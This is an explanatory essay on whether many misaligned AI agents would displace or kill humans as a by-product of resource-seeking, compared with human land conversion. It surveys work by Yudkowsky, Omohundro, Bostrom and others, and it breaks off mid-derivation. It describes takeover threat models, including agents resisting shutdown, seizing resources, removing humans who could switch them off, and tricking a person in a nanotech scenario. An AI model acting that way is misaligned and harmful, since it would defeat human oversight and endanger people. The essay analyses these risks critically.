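# Whether a large population of AI agents would displace humans as a by-product, and the comparison with humans converting land

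## The argument, step by step

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a large population of AI agents would displace or kill humans without any ill will toward them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools, software or machines. On this view, the agents would seek land, energy and matter for their own goals, and humans depend on the same resources. The harm to humans would be a by-product, meaning an effect the agents cause while pursuing something else, without aiming at it or needing it. The usual comparison is with land conversion, in which humans turn habitat into fields, pasture, towns and roads. This has deprived many other species of living space.

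The best-known version of the argument is a sentence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The AI would feel no hatred or love for people, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Yudkowsky is arguing that an AI could kill humans without any motive against them, so neutrality would not make it safe. An indifferent agent gives human survival no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do, so it has no reason to prefer the present use of the atoms to some other use.

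People who quote the sentence tend to leave out its context. Yudkowsky was describing one AI that already has molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and could therefore rework all the matter in the solar system unopposed. In a scenario he acknowledged was imagined, the AI might acquire this technology in about a week. It learns to predict how proteins fold, e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and pays or tricks one person to mix the vials. Much of what makes the scenario fatal comes from those powers, and a population of agents running factories and data centres would not start with them.

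The resources humans need to live are also more at stake than the atoms in their bodies. Eight billion people at roughly fifty kilograms each weigh 400 million tonnes, and the Earth weighs more than ten trillion times as much, so human bodies would add very little to an agent's supply of matter. Two years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argued that human survival takes scarce resources and that AIs may have other uses for them. Its example was a group of AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy and find uses for it that serve their goals better than keeping people alive.

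### Where it came from

The parts of the argument appeared separately. Yudkowsky had a draft of his chapter by August 2006, and the wording most people quote ("does not hate you, nor does it love you") comes from that draft. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the claim about resources its first full treatment in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would not need a desire for power to do this, since it can't win games while switched off and can win more of them with more computers.

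The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the idea its standard vocabulary in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper separates final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with a final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, including getting resources. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people with many different aims fill out tax returns, though nobody has a drive to do so. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. Most of the book is about what happens once there is a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

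In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) rejects the book's conclusion but calls it the nearest thing to a canonical case. It also criticizes AI safety for having no standard argument that a critic can answer. This criticism has some merit, since the works above differ on whether there is one AI or many, how fast it gains power, and whether it kills people by accident or on purpose.

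### The six premises

The list below is a reconstruction. It splits the argument finely enough for a reader to accept some parts and reject others.

1. Many capable AI agents come to act without effective human direction.
2. Their goals give human survival little or no weight.
3. More land, energy and matter would serve those goals, so the agents seek more.
4. What they seek includes what humans live on.
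5. Leaving humans enough costs more than the agents will pay.
6. Nobody stops them.

The key word in premise 1 is "effective". The premise would be true of a company whose human owners still approved every decision but could no longer follow what its agents were doing. As for "many", Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that by the time someone wrote the software for powerful AI, there might be a glut of hardware to run copies of it.

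The agents in premise 2 are misaligned, meaning their goals differ from those their makers or users intended. Most forms of misalignment are less drastic than theirs. For example, an agent that cheats on its tasks is misaligned but may still care whether people live.

The resources in premise 3 include compute (chips and the power to run them) and sites for mines, factories and power stations. Premise 4 is a separate step because the agents might look for resources elsewhere. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, notes that most resources are ultimately in space, but it also describes AI systems taking what others own by any method from trade to murder. Waste heat could also harm humans without taking any of their land, since nearly all energy used for computing and industry eventually turns into heat.

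Premise 5 is a comparison, and it helps to write it as one. Taking what humans live on pays for the agents when

C > W + T + F

Here C is what the agents would gain by using the humans' share themselves, W is the worth that their goals give to human survival, T is what they gain from trading or working with living humans, and F is what they would lose by taking the share from people who resist. All four are measured in progress towards the agents' own goals. Yudkowsky, in a challenge that Caplan (2016) reprinted and answered, calls leaving humans alive an "opportunity cost", and that cost is C. If the agents are completely indifferent to humans, W is zero, but T and F could still be large enough to protect people. The online companion to the 2025 book's fifth chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, makes two central points. One is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem,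 which would make T small. The other is that AI is unlikely to care about humans even a little, which would make W zero.

That leaves F, and with it premise 6. "Nobody" has to include other AI agents as well as governments and armies. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky allows that a majority of friendly AIs could protect humans from a few unfriendly ones, provided the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself. He thought this condition would probably not hold, because he expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence. If growth is slower and there are many agents, the question is much more open.

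### Why intelligence need not bring kindness

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reply to a natural objection to premise 2, that an AI clever enough to run the world would also see that killing everyone is wrong. The thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve whatever goal the AI has. His examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that calculates decimal places of pi forever. More intelligence would make the first AI better at counting sand, but nothing in the counting would lead it to ask whether sand is worth counting.

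The thesis is related to David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every moral truth and still not be motivated to act on any of them. Bostrom also offers ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override any belief. An agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or the machine might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

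Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and says only that the man could still be an excellent planner. It is fair to define intelligence as planning skill, but doing so makes the thesis weaker as well as easier to defend. Someone who thinks full rationality includes moral insight can accept the thesis and still hope that real AI systems will be rational in that fuller sense.

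The larger limit is that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. Bostrom notes some exceptions even to the possibility claim, since a very dim system cannot hold very complicated goals, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long. He also says that if designers can engineer an agent's goals reliably, the obvious prediction is that it will pursue the goals they chose. He does think an AI that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is a guess about engineering from 2012, and premise 2 depends far more on guesses of this kind than on the thesis. The thesis removes one reason for disbelieving the premise. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but remained sceptical about AI doom.

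### What "leaving humans behind" can mean

People who worry about AI agents often say that the agents would leave humans behind, which could mean several outcomes, some much worse than others. Humans might die, they might survive on a shrinking share of the Earth as the agents take the rest, or they might keep their homes and food but lose all influence over the world's future.

Loss of influence requires little more than premise 1 and that nobody reverses it, so it could happen even if the agents were fond of people. Confinement also requires the premises about resources, but only a weak form of premise 5, because the agents still give up some resources to leave humans a share, though a smaller one than humans have now. Death requires the full-strength form of premise 5, in which that share falls below subsistence, the minimum of food, water, shelter and energy that a person needs to live.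 An argument can therefore succeed for one outcome and fail for another, and evidence that humans are losing influence is not enough to show that they will starve. But one outcome can lead to another, because people without influence are badly placed to defend their share.

Yudkowsky drew part of this distinction in 2008. He imagined an "AI tribe" that either wins a war against the human tribe and wipes humans out, or comes to dominate the economy and steers the future towards goals that humans would find worthless. He counted both as existential catastrophes. He did not include confinement, the outcome that the comparison with wildlife most readily suggests.

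### By-product and deliberate killing

An agent could also kill humans on purpose, without hating them, because they are in a position to interfere. Bostrom gives both routes in one footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The first half of that sentence gives a motive for deliberate killing, and the second half explains death as a by-product. Agents could have a motive to kill deliberately even if resources were plentiful, as long as humans could still switch them off or build a rival AI. That danger is therefore greatest early on, while people hold real power. By-product deaths would come late, after the agents' industry had grown large enough to encroach on what humans use.

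A weaker agent also has less reason to attack. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that are indifferent to humans and could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten them. A lower chance of winning reduces such an agent's motive to fight, because it has to weigh what it expects from fighting against what it expects from cooperating. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It will fight only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. This calculation does not deter agents that harm humans purely as a by-product, because they are not fighting anyone and may not be paying attention to humans at all.

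Displacement as a by-product and deliberate removal can happen together. If agents take farmland out of indifference and the farmers resist, the agents acquire an instrumental reason to remove the farmers. But an argument that addresses one risk often doesn't address the other. The plentiful metal in asteroids may ease the worry about by-product deaths, but not the worry about an agent that fears being switched off.

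### Which premises people dispute most

Few critics dispute the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possible minds, and premise 4 is hard to deny if the agents stay on Earth and keep growing. The main disagreement is over premises 2, 3 and 5. The argument needs all six premises, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 per cent.

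Critics of premise 2 dispute whether the AI systems that companies actually train would care so little about people. The main qualification to premise 3 comes from Bostrom himself. His strongest case for unlimited resource-seeking concerns a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He writes that agents competing with others of similar power may find expansion not worthwhile, and that "we do not currently fully comprehend" the strategic considerations involved. Premise 3 therefore remains unresolved for a large population of agents.

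Premise 5 is probably the easiest to challenge, because it depends on relative sizes. If the agents come to command far more than humans need, then C is small compared with everything else they have, and a value of W only slightly above zero would be enough to keep people alive. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares insist that AI would not care even a small amount, since their conclusion would be in doubt if it did.

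## The comparison with cities and farms

People who repeat the argument usually point to an animal that lost its home to a human project and warn that humans could lose theirs in the same way, rather than going through the premises one by one. Few dispute that humans have displaced animals like this. The implications for AI agents are less obvious and depend partly on which animal the speaker picks.

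### Anthills, highways and gorillas

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the anthill comparison in October 2015, in reply to a teacher's question on Reddit. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. His example was a person in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill, even though that person doesn't hate ants. Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* has the text, and UPI (2015) reported it. The passage reappears almost word for word in Hawking's last book, which World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quoted after his death.

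Elon Musk made the comparison with a road instead of a dam. "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road," he said in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), as reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*. In a later interview, the transcript of which was reposted on the academic blog apicciano, the interviewer reminded him that he had once expected AI to treat people like house cats and had since switched to anthills. Musk replied that the anthill only illustrated how AI could destroy people without hating them, and called it "a risk not a prediction".

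In a short film that the Guardian released in 2023, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that people love animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He thought fully autonomous AI systems would by default treat humans in a similar way. His comparison goes further than Musk's, in which the road builders feel nothing about the ants, because it implies that even an AI with some affection for people might displace them.

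Other writers compare humans with apes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell named the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines much more intelligent than they are. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), by Katja Grace and two co-authors, collects these statements and turns them into a short argument, starting from the premise that humans tend to win when they and other animals want the same land. Musk said in Axios' *Elon Musk* that humans pushed the other primates "into a very small habitat" and that something similar was "one possible outcome for us".

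Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made the same point in a 2026 interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Superinteligência fora de controle pode ser mais perigosa que arma nuclear*. He said that people wrongly imagine AIs would need a grudge to harm humans, when humans could simply lose a competition for resources. He also said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect."

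Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), a piece by an animal-rights group, describes another interview, in which Soares spoke of AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal". One of the news anchors then said that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it and puts down poison because she doesn't want ants there. She removes the ants deliberately, unlike the dam builder in Hawking's example, who floods an anthill as a by-product of making electricity.

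The choice of animal also changes how bad the outcome looks. The dam in Hawking's analogy would destroy an ant colony, but the species would survive. Ants in general are doing well. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion are alive and that they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. Gorillas have declined steeply and lost much of their range, but both species survive in the remaining forest, so they illustrate confinement better than extinction.

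### What humans have done to other species

Farms account for nearly all of the land that humans have converted to cities and farms. Our World in Data, using United Nations statistics, estimates that farming takes up a little under half of the world's habitable land (land that is neither barren nor under ice). This is about 48 million square kilometres, or five times the area of the United States. Towns, roads and other built-up land cover about 1 per cent of habitable land.

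Livestock take up roughly four-fifths of farmland, counting both pasture and feed crops, but supply less than a fifth of the world's calories. People could feed themselves on much less land if they ate fewer animals, so they converted much of this habitat to satisfy a preference rather than to survive. This gives some reason to doubt that AI agents would stop expanding once they had enough to run on.

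Land conversion is also the main way humans harm other species on land. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), a body of more than a hundred governments, ranked the causes of nature's decline since 1970 in its 2019 global assessment. On land and in fresh water, land-use change came first, followed by direct exploitation (hunting, fishing and logging). In the sea, the order was reversed. Jaureguiberry and colleagues combined all the regions in a 2022 study and again found changes in land and sea use in first place, exploitation second and pollution third.

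The high rank of exploitation complicates the comparison because exploitation is deliberate. A whaler doesn't hate whales, but he kills them because their bodies are worth money. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms describes something closer to whaling than to flooding an anthill, since the AI would be using the material people are made of. The by-product argument depends on the larger but less dramatic harm, in which animals starve or fail to breed because others are using their habitat.

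The effects of land conversion are visible in the total weight of the world's mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes and wild marine mammals about 40 million, while humans weigh about 390 million and their livestock about 630 million. In 2025 the same group estimated that wild mammals weighed roughly 200 million tonnes in 1850, about the same as humans and domestic mammals combined. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, and the human and domestic total has grown more than fivefold. Land conversion explains only part of this change, since whaling caused much of the marine loss.

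IPBES also estimated that about one million of the world's roughly eight million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades. This threat is the unplanned result of a very large number of separate decisions to clear a wood, drain a marsh or fence a pasture, most of which made sense to the person making them.

### The analogy as an argument

Laid out in steps, the comparison runs roughly as follows.

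1. Humans displaced many other species without hating them.
2. They did so because their numbers and demands were growing, they had far more power than the animals, the animals had no say, and both wanted the same places.
3. A large population of misaligned AI agents would be in the same position towards humans.
4. So the agents would probably displace humans, without hating them.

An argument like this depends on whether the shared features caused the result, because two things can have a lot in common and still turn out differently. The features in step 2 caused the damage. The absence of hatred, the main emphasis of the anthill stories, caused none of it. It matters because it shows that such damage doesn't require hatred, which removes one reason for feeling safe.

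The comparison's point about growing numbers applies easily to AI. The human population has grown from about a billion in 1800 to more than eight billion now, and software can multiply much faster. Soares asks readers of Exame to imagine AIs that think a thousand times faster than people, make a million copies of themselves and run a fully automated economy. It is harder to assume that AI agents in the near future will be more powerful than humans, but the argument is about a time when they would be.

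The anthill stories usually leave out the competition for the same places, because mentioning a road makes it obvious. AI Impacts includes it and concludes that humans will "lose control over the future" and that the future will lose most of its value. That conclusion is much broader than a claim about losing land. Humans could lose land to AI agents without losing all control, and a future under AI control loses most of its value only if what the agents want is nearly worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, likes the species comparison as a two-sentence explanation of AI risk but says it is "very far from airtight logic".

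If every feature in step 2 also applied to AI agents, displacement would be expected, and anyone who disagreed would have to explain what would prevent it. Critics mostly reply that important features do not apply.

### Humans make AI systems

AI companies choose their systems' goals, test early versions, and discard the ones that behave badly. Gorillas had no part in making humans, and this is probably the largest difference between the two cases.

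*Beware Othering AIs* (2026), a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that AIs are more like children than an alien species, because people are making them "in our own image" and giving them human culture. Like children, the post argues, they need teaching before they can join civilisation. It compares the fear of free AIs with the old claim, which proved false, that freed slaves would kill everyone in the United States. It also warns that people treated as barbarians for long enough may begin to act like them.

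One reader replied under the post that children can't become "unimaginably smarter than us". Teaching works on children partly because they grow into adults of about the same ability as everyone else, surrounded by many others who can restrain them. Soares answers instead that training isn't really design. He told Exame that companies grow an AI as one grows an organism, and that nobody understands what happens inside it. The AI picks up tendencies that helped it solve problems in training, and those can persist where they do no good, as the human taste for rich food does.

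Rise for Animals fears that AIs that inherit human culture could turn one of its arguments against humans. People often justify their treatment of animals by saying that humans are more intelligent, and an AI that learned this from human writing could apply it to humans. The fear has some basis, since the people who cleared the forests had human values too. But most human morality covers all humans, whatever their intelligence, and people do not generally think that a clever person may take a less clever person's house. An AI that absorbed ordinary human attitudes would also have read a great deal about the worth of human life. To treat humans as people treat animals, it would have to keep the excuse about intelligence and drop the much more common belief that people are special.

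The comparison can't show how well training will work. If training works well, the agents will care about people in a way that humans never cared about ants, and the comparison fails. If it works badly, having made the agents will not protect humans. This is the dispute over premise 2, and somebody who finds the anthill persuasive usually already believes that training will work badly.

### Property, law and speech

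Unlike gorillas, humans legally own land, and they have courts, police and armies to defend their ownership. AI agents that wanted a farmer's field would have to buy it, rent it or break the law. Humans can also talk to AI systems, bargain with them and discuss the danger in advance. No animal has been able to do any of this with people, and the inability to communicate may be one reason humans don't trade with ants.

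A defender of the comparison can reply that property rights are only as strong as whoever enforces them, and that human history has closer examples than animals do. The Indigenous peoples of North America had laws, diplomats and weapons, and the United States signed hundreds of treaties with them. Farrell and colleagues estimated in 2021 that Indigenous nations in what is now the contiguous United States have lost almost 99 per cent of their historical land. Many settlers wanted only to farm, but governments and settlers also removed people deliberately, so the loss was not purely a by-product. It still shows that being able to speak and sign contracts is not enough to keep land when the other side is much stronger and wants it.

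In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees never found the "off switch" for humanity, though they had reason to want it. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better. Humans have more ways to resist than chimpanzees had, but a superintelligence would know about all of them.

European settlers came from societies with their own laws, ships and supplies. AI agents, however, start out inside the human economy, running on machines that people own and power that people generate. Soares says the main obstacle for a hostile AI would be becoming self-sufficient, rather than killing people. Self-sufficiency takes an automated supply chain, and he thinks an obvious way to get one is to help humans automate their own economy. If he is right, law and ownership might work quite normally until that process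 was nearly complete. People would then have a long time to act, though possibly without much that looked like an emergency.

### Soil, rain and empty space

Farmers and wild animals want much the same land, because both depend on warmth, water and fertile soil. Ecologists have long held that two species cannot coexist indefinitely if they depend on the same scarce resource in the same way, and that species with different needs can live side by side. Humans have converted most of the good grassland and much of the good forest, but have left large parts of Antarctica and the Sahara alone.

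Machines don't need soil or rain, and the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that AI would have no reason to compete with people for the planet. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), an extract from one of his books, he writes that humans live in a "thin, wet film" on the Earth's surface, while AI would do best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space. He grants that within two hundred years humans might seem like ants to superintelligences, which could then dispose of them "even inadvertently". But he doubts that they would want to, partly because people already work so hard building data centres and mining the metals that AI uses.

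Defenders of the comparison can accept that machines have different needs and still deny that this keeps people safe. The machines are on Earth now, and so are the mines and factories that supply them. People and data centres both use electricity, water and flat ground near power lines, though only people need topsoil. Agents that prefer deserts might well start there, and whether they would expand onto farmland depends on how much land their compute requires. Stock's point about usefulness holds only while people are cheaper than robots.

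The engineers in Hawking's example want to build a reservoir where there is an anthill, though they have no use for the ants' food or soil. Similarly, an AI agent with no use for anything humans use could still harm people, for instance by heating or polluting the places where they live. The difference in needs makes direct competition for farmland less likely, especially early on, but it does less to rule out other kinds of harm as a by-product.

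### Did intelligence put humans in charge?

Russell, Ngo and AI Impacts all assume that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. AI Impacts also lists three objections to its own argument, all of them about this assumption.

One objection to the comparison is that intelligence and dominance don't go together among other animals. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them. If anything, moths have done better, since farming and hunting have pushed elephants out of most of their range. A defender of the comparison might answer that intelligence matters only above some threshold, once an animal can make complex tools and plan with others. This could well be true, but humans would be the only living species above that threshold, so there is very little evidence to test the idea.

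Another objection is that the term "cognitive abilities" is too broad. A calculator does sums better than any human, but this gives it no power over people. Anyone answering the objection has to specify which abilities count, and the plausible candidates are planning, persuasion, engineering and running organisations. That answer is reasonable, but it means that an AI's excellent scores in mathematics are, by themselves, little evidence of whether it could take land from people.

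The most interesting objection is that human dominance may come from culture, the ability to communicate and to store knowledge outside any one head, rather than from individual intelligence. A person alone in a forest, however clever, has no great advantage over a gorilla. The timing of farming also fits this explanation, since *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming is only about 12,000 years old. For roughly 96 per cent of the species' history, people with much the same brains as ours converted hardly any land to fields, though hunters had probably helped to wipe out many large animals before farming began.

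This objection weakens some versions of the comparison more than others. If culture is what matters, the lone superintelligence that Bostrom had in mind is a poor match for humanity's place among the apes. A large population of ordinary agents may be a better one, because they would begin with most of what humans have written down, and an agent that learned something new could pass it on by copying. Unlike gorillas, though, humans would still have human culture to draw on, as well as AI tools of their own.

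### Species that survive beside humans

Many animals survive alongside humans, and some, such as rats and pigeons, thrive. Humans also protect certain species at considerable cost, and parks and reserves cover about 17 per cent of the world's land. If humans do this for animals that can't pay or threaten them, AI agents might do at least as much for humans.

The United States had a real case much like Hawking's dam. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the habitat of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The Endangered Species Act protected the fish and made no exception for expensive projects. A year later Congress exempted the dam, and the reservoir filled. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers, and in 2022 the government took it off the list of threatened species.

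Either side could cite this case. The law halted a large dam project to protect a small fish, while the ants in Hawking's example had no such protection. But the fish was protected only because some people happened to care about it, and only until people with power decided they wanted the dam more.

Mountain gorillas are the most relevant conservation success. About 250 of them lived in the Virunga mountains in the early 1980s, and a smaller number in a nearby forest in Uganda. By 2018 the two populations together had passed a thousand, thanks to rangers, vets and money from tourists. But they live in two patches of forest surrounded by dense farmland, which is very close to the small habitat Musk described.

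Conservationists count a species as safe if enough of its members survive to breed, which would be a terrible standard for people. If the human population fell from eight billion to eight million, *Homo sapiens* would still count as safe, but 99.9 per cent of people would be gone. Anyone who cites nature reserves as a reason to hope for human survival should therefore say how many people would survive. Some AI researchers have suggested that rogue AIs might keep a few humans in a kind of zoo, or breed them as humans bred dogs. Soares told Exame that he finds these outcomes unlikely, and that they would not change his view that governments should ban building superintelligence.

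### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

A broader objection from ecology is that the comparisons with ants and gorillas use cases in which the stronger species did a lot of harm, and these are a small part of how species interact. Many relationships are mutualisms, in which both sides gain. Humans depend on bees for pollination and on gut bacteria for digestion. Geladas, grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, let wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch more rodents there. In other cases, the two sides avoid each other. Swimmers keep away from jellyfish, for example, but nobody has proposed eradicating them. Indifference is the most common relationship, as between people and most plankton.

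Greater power does not obviously change this pattern. Technology that made it easier to kill every jellyfish might also make it easier to keep them away from beaches. Similarly, an AI clever enough to destroy humanity would probably be better than any human at working out how to trade with people or stay out of their way. Greater capability makes every option easier, so we can't predict from capability alone which one the AI would choose.

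This is a good point about power, but the evidence from other species is weaker than it looks. Most pairs of species never want the same thing in the same place, so they would coexist whatever their dispositions. Humans, for example, have no wish to farm the sea where jellyfish live. Weaker species have fared much worse in the relevant cases, where a much stronger species had a use for their land. Any list of species now living peacefully beside us also leaves out those that were wiped out.

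Two of the ecological categories also match terms in the inequality behind premise 5. Mutualism protects the weaker side through the gains from working with it, and avoidance protects it through the damage a fight would cause. Either protection can end. Beekeepers look after honeybees, but intensive farming has harmed many wild bees whose pollination farmers didn't notice or need. Avoidance works only if the weaker side can hurt the stronger side or go somewhere else.

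A stronger group's indifference to a weaker one is harmless only while the stronger group has nothing to gain from the place where the weaker one lives. People are as indifferent to rainforest beetles as they are to plankton, but the beetles suffer when people clear the forest. Even plankton now live in water that human emissions have made warmer and more acidic. The by-product argument already assumes indifference, so it is odd to cite indifference as a reason for reassurance.

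The journalist Andrew Revkin, in *Good News for Earth*, proposes a mutualism on a much larger scale. He suggests that an AI that thrives on energy and information should value "a planet brimming with both", because a living world generates more information than a dead one. He hopes that humans would be among the species it conserved. When he put this to Google's Gemini, its reply called the economic argument compelling, but this is weak evidence because chatbots tend to be agreeable. Revkin calls the idea a hypothesis. One difficulty is that humans are the main cause of the loss of other species, so an AI that prized biodiversity for its information might have good reason to protect ecosystems such as the rainforest from people.

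### Risk and probability

The comparison shows that a power can destroy a weaker group's way of life without being hostile to it. Humans have done this to many other species, usually while pursuing other aims, and sometimes while being fond of the animals. The history of farming is therefore a sufficient answer to the claim that AI agents could not harm people on a large scale unless they hated them, and Musk was right to call his anthill scenario a risk.

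The comparison can't show how likely the harm is, because the estimate could be anywhere from very low to nearly certain depending on which species we count. IPBES estimates that about one species in eight faces extinction. All seven species of non-human great ape, our closest living relatives, are endangered or critically endangered, though none has died out. The Neanderthals and all other human species have disappeared, for reasons that researchers still debate. Ants, the most common example, are flourishing.

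To choose among the cases, we would need to know what the agents wanted, whether humans were in the way, and what the agents would give up by leaving humans alone. If we knew all that, we would not need the comparison with gorillas. The cases also all come from a single dominant species, with one evolutionary history and one set of appetites. Humans wanted meat, timber and living space, and so did their children. Evidence about wildlife cannot tell us whether AI agents would have a comparable reason to keep expanding, because that depends on the agents' goals.

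## Why more resources would serve most goals

Nobody knows what goals future AI agents will have. The usual defence of premise 3 is that agents with almost any goal would want more land, energy and matter, because these resources would help them achieve it. The argument was informal at first, but researchers later proved versions of it for simplified agents, and the proofs make it easier to see the assumptions it depends on.

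### From chess to power stations

Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that almost every goal benefits from more of four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work).

His chess robot shows how a harmless goal can lead to a demand for resources. In the version on Self-Aware Systems, the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Besides computers, it wants money for chess books and lessons, which gives it a reason to rob banks. Suppose a computer drawing 500 watts can play one game at a time. A million of them could play a million games at once and would draw 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Building and running them would also take metal, silicon, land and cooling. With twice as many computers and twice the power, the robot would win even more games.

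The robot would soon run short of strong human opponents. If chess programs count as good players, it can build its own opponents, which takes even more computers. If only humans count, it has a reason to keep a few thousand strong players alive, but not the rest of us. So the exact wording of a goal could matter a great deal to people even if it barely changes how much energy the agent seeks.

In the post on Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro also expects agents to acquire resources early, so that they can use them for longer and keep others from getting them. An agent would then divide its resources among its activities so that an extra unit would do equal good in each, which he calls the resource balance principle. This makes it hard for an agent to have enough. The robot would have a use for more energy as long as it could improve its moves, add a game, protect a backup or help it design a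 better computer.

He says an agent acts on these drives unless something explicitly contradicts them. A goal that gave enough weight to people would contradict the drives, so the harm he predicts depends on premise 2 as well as premise 3.

### Why an agent might not stop at enough

People often want more than they need because they want comfort or status. Bostrom argues that an AI without these motives would still have reasons to acquire more than the computing power needed to run its own mind. The value of a resource, he argues, depends on what technology can do with it. A medieval farmer, for example, would have had no use for uranium. With mature technology, an AI could turn almost any matter and energy into something that helped it, such as faster thinking, spare copies of itself or stronger defences. He thinks such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth of resources.

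An agent may keep seeking resources even if its goal has a natural stopping point. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still be wrong about the count or the quality, so it checks. Suppose the chance of an undetected fault is one in a thousand, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.0009 and the second by 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring whatever it needs for the checks, unless another action would serve its goal better.

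An agent that cared only about its home planet could also use material from elsewhere to calculate better ways of running the planet and to defend it. Bostrom expects expansion to take far fewer of an agent's resources once it can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds. After one successful launch, the copies could continue the expansion without further supplies from the agent.

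Impatience might not stop the expansion either. An agent that cares less about the distant future would place little value on resources it would gain in a hundred million years, but it would care just as little about the resources it would spend on a probe launched then, so the probe could still be worth launching.

These examples all depend on extra resources being easy to get. The paperclip agent keeps checking only because checking uses up nothing it values, and Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to expand may often find expansion not worth the investment. His reasoning makes it plausible that more resources nearly always have some value to an agent. But they are worth taking only if that value exceeds what the agent gives up to get them, and a mathematical model can state this comparison exactly.

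### The Regional Allocation Model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modeled an agent that decides where to gather resources and where to spend them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the Regional Allocation Model. The model divides the universe into regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action in each region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources, such as energy, matter or technology, among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones.

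A utility function represents the agent's goal by giving each outcome a number, which is higher the better the outcome serves the goal. In this model it is a sum over regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Each term depends only on the final state of one region. The agent picks a plan that maximizes U among those its resources allow.

Omohundro gave a reason to expect agents to have utility functions. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep travelling in circles, using up time and energy only to end up where it started. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that avoids every loss of this kind must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In practice, the pressure to become this consistent may be weak. Bostrom notes that inconsistent beliefs, a similar problem, do an agent little harm if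 it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

Suppose that humans live in region h and that the agent is indifferent to what happens there. In the model, Uₕ then has the same value, H, whatever state the region is in. To keep the rest of the derivation short, we treat resources as a single quantity, though the paper uses sets of separate items. Let V(r) be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions with r units of resources. V never falls as r grows, because the agent can always leave the extra units unused.

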